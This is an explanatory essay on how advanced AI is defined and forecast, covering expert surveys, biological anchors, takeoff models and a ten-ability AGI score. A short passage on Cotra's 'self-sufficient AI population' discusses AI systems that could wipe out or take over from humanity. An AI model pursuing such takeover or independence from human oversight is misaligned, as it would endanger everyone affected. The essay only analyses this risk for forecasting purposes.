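Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Typical answers in 2023 were a 10% chance that machines can do every task within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to get a probability for every year, then average the curves for each year. If three people put the chance by 2040 at 10%, 20% and 90%, the average for 2040 is 40%. The survey's headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's date.

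The curve they use, a gamma distribution, has only two adjustable numbers and usually can't pass through all three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, refitted the 2023 answers with curves that pass through all three, and the overall result barely changed. How the curves are combined matters more. Taking the median curve instead of the average gives a narrower range of dates, because a few extreme answers no longer stretch the range.

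### Every task or every occupation

The question about tasks concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as achieved "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents should ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

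The question about jobs concerns full automation of labour, which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable when "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." It is enough that such "machines could be built to carry out the task". The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility apply here too.

The table gives the year by which each survey found a 50% chance. The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those from 2024 come from Portfolio.hu. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

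| Survey | Respondents | HLMI (all tasks) | Full automation of labour (all occupations) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | about 2060 | 2164 | about 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap is odd because the two questions describe nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one large and complicated task. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, yet the researchers put it 56 years later.

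The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is the surveys' most important result for defining when AI is good enough. Eight years of AI progress, including the arrival of ChatGPT, moved the HLMI date by 19 years. Replacing "task" with "occupation" in the question moves the date by almost three times as much. Quoting only one of the dates can make AI researchers seem to expect automation very soon or very late, and writers nearly always quote the earlier one. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

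### Why the answers differ

Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap. The LessWrong post *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* points out that AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so the groups should be alike. The gap has also appeared in all four surveys.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so the curve fitting doesn't explain it either. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. When it asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for all tasks and 2% for all occupations.

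Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." Without it, someone who fears a war or an economic collapse might give a later date. But the middle respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 40 years and only a 10% chance of full automation of labour within 50 years. If these are the same event and only the assumption separates them, respondents must think science has at most a one in five chance of avoiding such disruption for the next 50 years (0.1 divided by 0.5). It seems unlikely that many AI researchers are that pessimistic.

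The two questions also differ in what people read just before answering. Before the labour question, people estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. They therefore have a very hard case in mind when they answer, while people who get the HLMI question have only the abstract phrase "every task". The surveys can't separate this effect from the effect of the word "occupation", because everyone who gets the labour question also gets the earlier questions. AI Impacts could test it by leaving out the earlier questions for half of this group.

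Some respondents may also have misread the labour question as asking when machines will actually take over the jobs. Sarma and colleagues read it that way in their RAND report, which describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question's instruction rules out this reading, but if specialists in AI forecasting can miss the instruction, so can a researcher who spends 15 minutes on the survey. The HLMI question carries the same instruction, so misreading explains the gap only if people overlook it more often when they are thinking about jobs. That seems likely enough, since the word "occupation" brings to mind employers and licences. Hinton's radiology forecast had a similar problem because it didn't separate the task of reading scans from the occupation of radiologist.

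The warm-up explanation looks the strongest, partly because the 2024 survey contains a similar oddity. Its median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054, twelve years after its date for machines outperforming people at every task. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since a machine could be better than every mathematician and still fail at a problem none of them has solved. But here too, respondents gave a later date when they had to picture one specific, very hard piece of work.

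Researchers also disagree about jobs far more than the headline date of 2116 suggests. Adamczewski found that their probabilities for full automation of labour by 2080 or 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and the other near 100%. The 2116 date falls between the two groups' views and doesn't represent either. Some respondents said that machines would never be able to do every job, and AI Impacts recorded these answers as 100 million years. Partly for that reason, the average curve for labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

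Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This is more useful than quoting 2047 on its own, but it hides the gap between the answers to the two questions. A reader who sees only 2073 can't tell how much the date depends on a single word in the question.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys also vary how people give their answers. Half of the respondents get fixed probabilities and fill in the years, while the other half get fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and fill in the probabilities. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for the people who filled in years and 34 years away for those who filled in probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines these two results, which correspond to about 2040 and about 2057.

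One possible reason is that the periods act as a hint. Someone who sees a list running up to 40 years may think 10 years is short and give it a low probability, whereas someone with an empty box can write 10 or 20. The effect also appeared in 2016 and 2022.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost identical. For example, the combined estimate in 2022 put HLMI 37 years away, and in 2023 even the question format that gave the later of the two dates put it closer than that. The researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner, though the survey can't establish how soon they expected it.

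### Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but the surveys also ask about 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it within a year if the lab chose to. In 2023, researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

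The researchers' forecasts had not always been too cautious. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later predicted dates in the 2023 survey. The predicted dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople were also later, which is consistent with the delays in driverless cars.

Researchers were far too cautious about mathematics. The 2024 survey asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, 21 months after the survey, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that by October AI had solved hundreds of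 other important open problems. Thinking about a concrete, difficult case may have made respondents more careful, but it made this forecast less accurate.

Researchers in 2023 also misjudged the order in which AI would gain certain abilities, or at least the time between them. They expected AI to write a bestseller about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which also produced the ride-hailing forecast, allows a more systematic check. Its experts include computer scientists, economists and people from the technology industry (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey and asks mainly about distant events, whereas many of the panel's questions have a fixed date a year or two away. The institute can therefore score the answers while the forecasters still remember their reasons.

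Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of these forecasts with what happened. His own forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table were higher than most of the panel's.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open maths problem | AI researchers in December 2024: 50% by about 2054. Todd: 7% by the end of 2027 | OpenAI published a solution in September 2026 |
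| Score on FrontierMath (research-level maths) | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

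Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and many of his forecasts assumed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% reflects as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%, so AI can look nearly hopeless at a benchmark a year or two before mastering it.

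One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster was careless. The panel's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. That works out to about 6% a year for 15 years, if the chance is the same each year until AI succeeds. Todd gave 7% for the whole period to the end of 2027. Events with a probability of 6% or 7% should happen about once in 15 tries, so anyone who makes enough forecasts will see a few of them.

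The stronger evidence against the forecasters is that all five misses in the table are in the same direction. But the misses are related, because FrontierMath and the open problems both measure mathematical ability, and the gains in programming and revenue come largely from the same improvement in models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement would get all five wrong.

The forecasts were also more accurate about AI's effects than about its abilities. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large change in employment or economic output by now, and none has appeared. The experts' forecast for robotaxis in 2027 looks too high, so the maths results don't show that every AI forecast underestimates the pace of progress.

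According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI's abilities the most, and experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but their six-month predictions were about right if read as six to 18 months. The heads of driverless car companies were wrong by many years, so there is no general rule for how far to trust people who are selling the technology. Superforecasters have since adjusted their forecasts, and in spring 2026 they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

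### What the surveys can support

Response rates in the last three surveys were 10% to 17%, so the people who replied may be unusual. AI Impacts checked for this in the 2023 survey and found fairly small effects. Women were about a third less likely than average to take part, but they made up only around a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they expected HLMI sooner than others did, so a balanced sample would have given a slightly earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI might arrive, so enthusiasts and campaigners are unlikely to dominate the results. This also means that most answers are quick guesses by people who know AI well but have rarely considered the question.

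A bigger gap in the sample is researchers at the leading AI companies, who are probably under-represented because their companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. These researchers have seen models that outsiders haven't, and including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier. But they also have money and reputations at stake. The surveys also leave out people who know the jobs. An AI researcher who estimates when machines could replace a surgeon may know little about surgery, just as Hinton knew little about what radiologists do.

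The 2024 answers are also two years old and predate all the results in the table. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews ran a much less careful poll, asking 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that it already exists, and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Comparing these figures with the 2042 date wouldn't show how opinion has changed, because the two definitions differ. The Cybernews definition leaves out physical work and only requires AI to match a well-trained person across many tasks, while HLMI has to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

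That requirement also limits how much we can learn about HLMI from the breakthroughs in mathematics. As with the Metaculus checklists, the date depends on the item that takes AI the longest to achieve. The survey's tasks include installing the wiring in a house, and a proof about fluids is little evidence of when a robot will be able to do that.

More generally, sceptics complain that people always put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. If so, the predicted date would recede by a year every year, and the forecasts would carry no information. But this pattern could arise because someone who expects human-level AI in a hundred years has little reason to write about it. AI Impacts avoids that problem by asking people who hadn't volunteered a prediction, and their answers don't fit the pattern well. They put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, about 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. Only the last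 two fall within the 15-to-25-year range, and the forecasts for full automation of labour have never come near it.

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years earlier. If the forecast had always been 20 years away, the date would have moved eight years later. The forecast could still stay a fixed number of years away from now on. If a survey at the end of 2026 again found HLMI 18 years away, the date would move later, to 2044, despite mathematical results that researchers hadn't expected from AI until the 2050s.

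## Transformative AI and the Biological Anchors forecast

The Metaculus checklists and the AI Impacts surveys set the threshold by what AI can do. It can also be set by how much AI changes the world. Karnofsky (2016) did this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to explain why Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he worked for, planned to fund work to reduce the risks of advanced AI.

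### Defining the threshold by its effect

Karnofsky called AI transformative if it changes civilisation at least as much as the invention of farming or the Industrial Revolution did. This avoids arguments about which abilities matter. A system that invented new technologies far faster than people do would count even if it couldn't hold a conversation or assemble a model Ferrari. Having every ability on a checklist would not be enough if the world stayed much the same.

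The drawback of this definition is that people can confirm that transformative AI has arrived only afterwards. The term "Industrial Revolution" became common in English about a century after the event began. Someone judging Karnofsky's forecast would also have to decide whether AI caused the transition. The definition doesn't help a government tell whether next year's model will be transformative.

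Karnofsky knew that his definition left a lot to judgement, so he added a more detailed one. AI meets it if any of these is true:

- It could do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
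- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The first two descriptions reintroduce ability as a criterion. Researchers could in principle test the one about jobs before anything in the economy had changed, which makes it more useful as a warning. But meeting it no longer guarantees the effect Karnofsky cared about, and he acknowledged that neither definition strictly implies the other. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years (by 2036).

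His colleague Ajeya Cotra later quantified the effect. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she describes it as economic growth ten times faster than today's, with the world economy doubling about every 2.5 years instead of every 25. Statisticians can measure such growth, but still only after it has happened.

### How much computation would be enough

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked when an AI developer could afford enough computation to train a transformative system. She measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Nobody knew how many operations the training would need, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation it took to produce a brain. She assumed that a brain does about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

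One estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI counts the operations a human brain performs from birth to peak productivity. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for about a billion seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra thought this was far too low because AI systems learn from much more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, had trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of reading. She multiplied the figure by roughly 1,000 but still doubted the result, because several companies could already have afforded such a system and none had built one.

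The count could also start with the first animals that had neurons. If about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, and each had a nervous system like a tiny worm's that did 10⁴ operations a second, together they did 10²⁵ operations a second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since those first animals, that comes to 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra put most weight on a third approach, which starts from the finished brain and asks what it would take to train a neural network of similar power. She assumed that the network would do 10¹⁶ operations for each second of experience and have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The total is then:

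operations = (operations per second of experience) × (seconds per training example) × (number of examples)

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, and researchers had measured roughly how fast. Cotra was most uncertain about the seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length. A language model's prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, but developers training a system to learn how to master a new profession might wait months to find out whether a change helped. She therefore used three versions, with horizons of one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. In a final comparison, she assumed the network had only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

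### From computation to a date

Three trends make a given amount of training more affordable. Cotra assumes that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions are described in *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends.

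Without the ceilings, the calculation is short:

years = log₁₀(needed ÷ available) ÷ yearly growth in powers of ten

Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion in 2025 and a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶. If algorithms have become four times as efficient since 2020, that is equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. The middle neural network version requires 3 × 10³⁴, about 19 million times as many, which is a gap of 7.3 powers of ten. Each year, falling prices close 0.12 powers of ten of that gap, better algorithms another 0.12 and higher spending 0.15. Together they close 0.39 a year, equivalent to growth of about 2.5 times a year, so closing the whole gap takes 7.3 ÷ 0.39, or about 19 years.

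If growth were 0.78 powers of ten a year (about sixfold), the wait would be about nine years. Doubling the growth rate, measured in powers of ten, halves the wait for any requirement. The table applies the formula to all six comparisons, using the weights and medians Epoch AI reports.

| Comparison | Cotra's weight | Median operations needed | Wait from 2025 at 2.5 times a year | Wait at six times a year |
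|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 2 years | 1 year |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² | 12 years | 6 years |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ | 15 years | 7 years |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 19 years | 9 years |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ | 25 years | 13 years |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 35 years | 18 years |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every comparison is much too low.

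The highest median requirement is ten trillion times the lowest, but the waits at the slower growth rate differ by only 33 years. At that rate, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. The date is much more sensitive to the growth rate.

Cotra's full model gives later dates than the formula, partly because of the ceilings. After 19 years of doubling, for example, the training run would cost more than $600 billion, which is over her spending limit. According to Epoch AI, the model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Her more cautious assumptions gave a median of 2090 and her more aggressive ones gave 2040, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

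### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can score a median of 2050 yet, but the assumptions behind it can be compared with what has happened since.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median forecast ten years earlier, to about 2040. Her most important reason was that she was now forecasting a less capable system. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything remote workers do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers could then build the rest. For example, if people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, and AI researchers made the field ten times faster, it would take one year.

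Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. At her growth rate, correcting this moves the forecast about two and a half years earlier. A few things suggested a later date. For example, companies had not yet found as many commercial uses for language models as she had expected.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy published a model by Tom Davidson that accounts for AI speeding up AI research. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, closing that gap would take about ten years. His model's median was three years, because investment rises as AI becomes more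 valuable and because AI does a growing share of the research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to become significantly superhuman within another year.

Davidson's model originally put full automation of the economy around 2040. A 2025 revision, *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time*, raised the model's growth rate for effective compute from 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on an estimate by Epoch AI. That alone moved the date to late 2034. A second change had a larger effect. The revision assumes that the best models of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the work of AI research, which implies that full automation needs about 5,000 times less effective compute than Davidson thought. With both changes, the date is late 2028, and the average across slow, central and fast scenarios is about 2030.

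The first change is based on measured trends, but the second is based on a guess, and the revision acknowledges that the 2.5% is hard to support with evidence. The revision's fast scenario, in which AI can do every task by the end of 2026, will almost certainly not happen.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the main error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%, a threefold improvement. Her forecasts of spending and of computation per dollar were fairly accurate. Like the 2025 revision, this review relies on Epoch AI's data, so it doesn't independently confirm that revision. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress by comparing two families of language models and finds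 about a 3.5-fold improvement each year.

That correction alone raises growth in the worked example from 0.39 to 0.75 powers of ten a year and cuts the wait from 19 years to about ten. The real wait would be even shorter, because the faster progress had been going on since 2020.

Cotra's main source for algorithms found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate in her forecast because she suspected that researchers make faster progress on narrow problems with clear benchmarks than they would on a transformative system. As Astral Codex Ten explains, later research found that progress is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet was an easy task. Her adjustment therefore went in the wrong direction, and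 even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

Effective compute can't keep growing this fast for long. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* forecasts that spending will become a constraint around 2030, when the data centres for the next generation of models would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars. Energy, chips and data could also limit growth. If AI is not transformative by then, it could take much longer to become so than the recent growth rate implies.

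### Whether enough computation is enough

These dates all depend on the assumption that a developer with enough computation can train a transformative system. Cotra had estimated an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation. If the methods are missing something essential, a very expensive training run on the forecast date would not produce transformative AI.

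Kannegieter thinks that AI still needs one or two breakthroughs in abstract reasoning, and objects to the assumption in Davidson's model that existing algorithms suffice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, criticized the whole approach in 2021. He argued that AI would probably use computation in a completely different way from brains, so the amount a brain uses can't show how much AI needs.

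A 2022 discovery about training shows how much the comparison with the brain affects the forecast. Researchers at DeepMind found that, for a given amount of computation, developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little data. Correcting this made training more efficient, so it should have brought transformative AI closer. But Cotra's method sets the model's size by analogy with the brain, and a model of that size now needed more data and therefore more computation. Readers of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued about whether a gain in efficiency should delay the forecast. The delay disappears if the forecaster fixes the required performance instead of the size, but nobody knows what performance a transformative system needs either.

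In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky said that most of Yudkowsky's critique targeted assumptions the report didn't make about how people would develop transformative AI. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he also argued that the method puts limits on when transformative AI will arrive rather than giving a date. If brute-force training on the scale of evolution would work, then transformative AI should arrive roughly by the year when someone can afford that training, and a cleverer method would only make it arrive sooner. This is a reasonable use of the numbers, but the upper limit still depends on brute force working, which is the point in dispute.

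The record since 2020 gives the method some support. Astral Codex Ten argues that AI has improved mainly because developers used more computation, as Cotra expected and many of her critics did not. But this shows only that more computation makes AI better, not that any particular amount makes it transformative. Developers have so far reached only one of her comparisons, the human lifetime. According to *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time*, the best models at the end of 2024 had used about 10²⁷ operations' worth of effective compute measured against 2022 algorithms. Measured against 2020 algorithms, that is roughly 10²⁸, the median for a human lifetime, yet world economic growth has not risen tenfold. Cotra gave that comparison a weight of only 5%, so this is hardly a failure of her forecast. But even if developers reach the next median, someone would still have to test what the system can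 do to determine whether it is transformative.

The threshold is also only loosely connected to the calculation. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same comparisons with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. A brain's worth of computation is at best a guide to when AI will match human abilities, while tenfold growth depends on what people then do with that AI.

### From ability to effect

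In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economic effects of AI will take decades to appear, as those of electricity did. Factory owners gained little at first from installing electric power. The large gains came after they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and worked out new ways of organising and training workers. Better generators would not have removed the need for these changes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and other organisations to go through a similar process with AI, and to move particularly slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

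In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan set out a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. But they argue that how fast AI changes society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. So the two sides now disagree more about how quickly the rest of the world can respond than about how fast AI is improving.

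Arithmetic gives some support to the slower view. If AI does 90% of the work in a project 100 times faster and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 100 = 0.109 of the original time, making it about nine times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only ten times faster, or twice as fast if AI's share were half the work. Medical research faces a similar limit when doctors in a clinical trial must wait two years to see whether a drug works.

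This example treats the mix of work as fixed, so it overstates how firm the limit is. When some tasks come to take almost no time or money, people do many more of them. For example, researchers might run thousands of simulations to decide which single trial is worth the wait. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* makes this point about AI research and predicts a larger overall gain than AI's share of the old tasks suggests.

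People who expect rapid transformation think AI will speed up its own adoption, starting with the companies that develop it. In a January 2026 post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. The industry has few consumer-facing rules, its staff like new technology, and its companies are already automating as much of their own research as they can. If a supplier were slow to automate, an AI company could do that work itself.

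Davidson's model depends heavily on this. It counts a task as automatable if organisations would find it profitable to automate and could make the necessary changes within a year. It then assumes that AI does a task as soon as it can. *Takeoff Speeds Update Crunch Time* concedes that if research teams took a few years to adopt each new system, the feedback between AI and AI research would be slower.

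Governments could also deliberately slow AI development. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update pointed out that nuclear power and human cloning are tightly regulated, and that advanced chip factories are expensive and easy to monitor. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that ignored it would omit one of the most important influences on the date. Another reader replied that people probably won't demand such rules until it is too late.

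The evidence so far suggests slow adoption outside the software industry. Six years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, its cars carry perhaps 1% of American ride-hailing trips. According to Todd, AI has not yet caused any large change in economic output, even though OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. But until recently AI could do only parts of most jobs, so its slow adoption is weak evidence of how quickly employers would adopt a system that could do a whole job.

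Both sides could be right about different parts of the economy. AI companies might automate their research within a year or two of being able to, while construction firms and hospitals take decades. In that case, Cotra's 2022 threshold would arrive long before tenfold growth. The important question would then be whether the AI produced by automated research can remove the remaining bottlenecks, for instance by designing robots cheap enough to use for building houses. No one has data on that yet. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest indicator to watch in the meantime. If AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, planners should revise any assumption that they have a long time to prepare.

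### A self-sufficient AI population

Cotra now avoids the term AGI because people can argue endlessly about whether it has already arrived. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, she proposes forecasting a self-sufficient AI population instead. This is a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

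Such a population would have to do a lot of physical work. Robots would maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. At first the AI systems could make room for more copies by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres. Over time they would also need to replace raw materials that ran out and protect themselves from events such as solar storms.

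Cotra thinks this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten, by early 2036. Her 2020 model put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 18%. The thresholds differ, but she now expects extreme changes much sooner than she did then.

Cotra's proposed threshold requires deployment as well as ability, so AI that could run a chip factory would not count while people still ran all the factories. She considers this an advantage because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after they can, and anyone who doubts that disagrees with her about substance rather than definitions. The threshold is also directly connected to the risk she studies, because an AI system that wiped out humanity before it could maintain its own power supply would soon stop working too. But she warns against treating the threshold as the start of the danger, because AI could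 take over while still relying on people for physical work.

Whether machines could manage without any humans is a more vivid criterion than "most economically valuable work", and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of exam questions, but it is much harder to test. Nobody can remove every human to check, so judges would have to estimate how the machines would manage. Cotra expects a period when robots and AI do most of the work, a few people still help, and nobody is sure whether those people are essential. Brooks and his critics already disagree about whether Waymo's remote workers are essential, and a taxi service is far simpler than a chip supply chain. A forecaster could partly address this by setting smaller tests, such as a chip factory and its power supply running for a year with nobody on site. Passing that test would show only that the machines could manage for a year while the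 rest of the human economy still supplied them.

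## Scoring AGI as a percentage of human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Evaluators can check this with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give people, whereas Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would be very hard to test for. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of its best-known critics.

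### Ten abilities, ten points each

The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of test results. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on others, but their vocabulary scores don't predict their reaction times as well. Psychologists used a statistical method called factor analysis to find groups of tests whose scores rise and fall together, and treat each group as measuring one broad ability. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten of these abilities, gave each 10% of the total score, and defined AGI as a system that scores 100%.

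| Ability | Examples of what the tests ask | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in American Advanced Placement exams | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document, write an essay | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a set of patterns, plan a trip around fixed dates | 0% | 7% |
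| Working memory | Reverse a list, answer questions about a film just shown | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Retell a story two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Spot what is missing from a picture, rotate a shape mentally | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech, repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
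| Speed | Read, copy and calculate quickly, react to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point rise came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Most of the rest came from reasoning and mathematics.

Many of the points depend on reaching a fixed mark. To earn the four points for not inventing facts, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, according to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025). A successor that cut this to 10% would still earn none of the four points. Visual reasoning also requires a fixed mark, 80% on each of five benchmarks. On part of one of them, GPT-4o scored 44% and GPT-5 scored 71%, but GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning. The total score can therefore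 stay the same while models improve, then rise sharply when they reach a mark.

### Long-term memory

GPT-5's worst result was for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. An evaluator shows the system some material, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, then asks about the material in a new session with outside tools switched off. The system may have to retell a 3,000-word story or match names to faces. In another test, a user asks the system to always use the Oxford comma, and a week later the evaluator checks whether it still does. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Developers freeze a model's weights at the end of training, so it learns nothing lasting from the people who use it.

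Developers can work around this by letting a model read far more text at once, so that today's conversation can include last week's, or by letting it search a store of documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that processing long texts takes a lot of computation and fails when a job builds up weeks of context.

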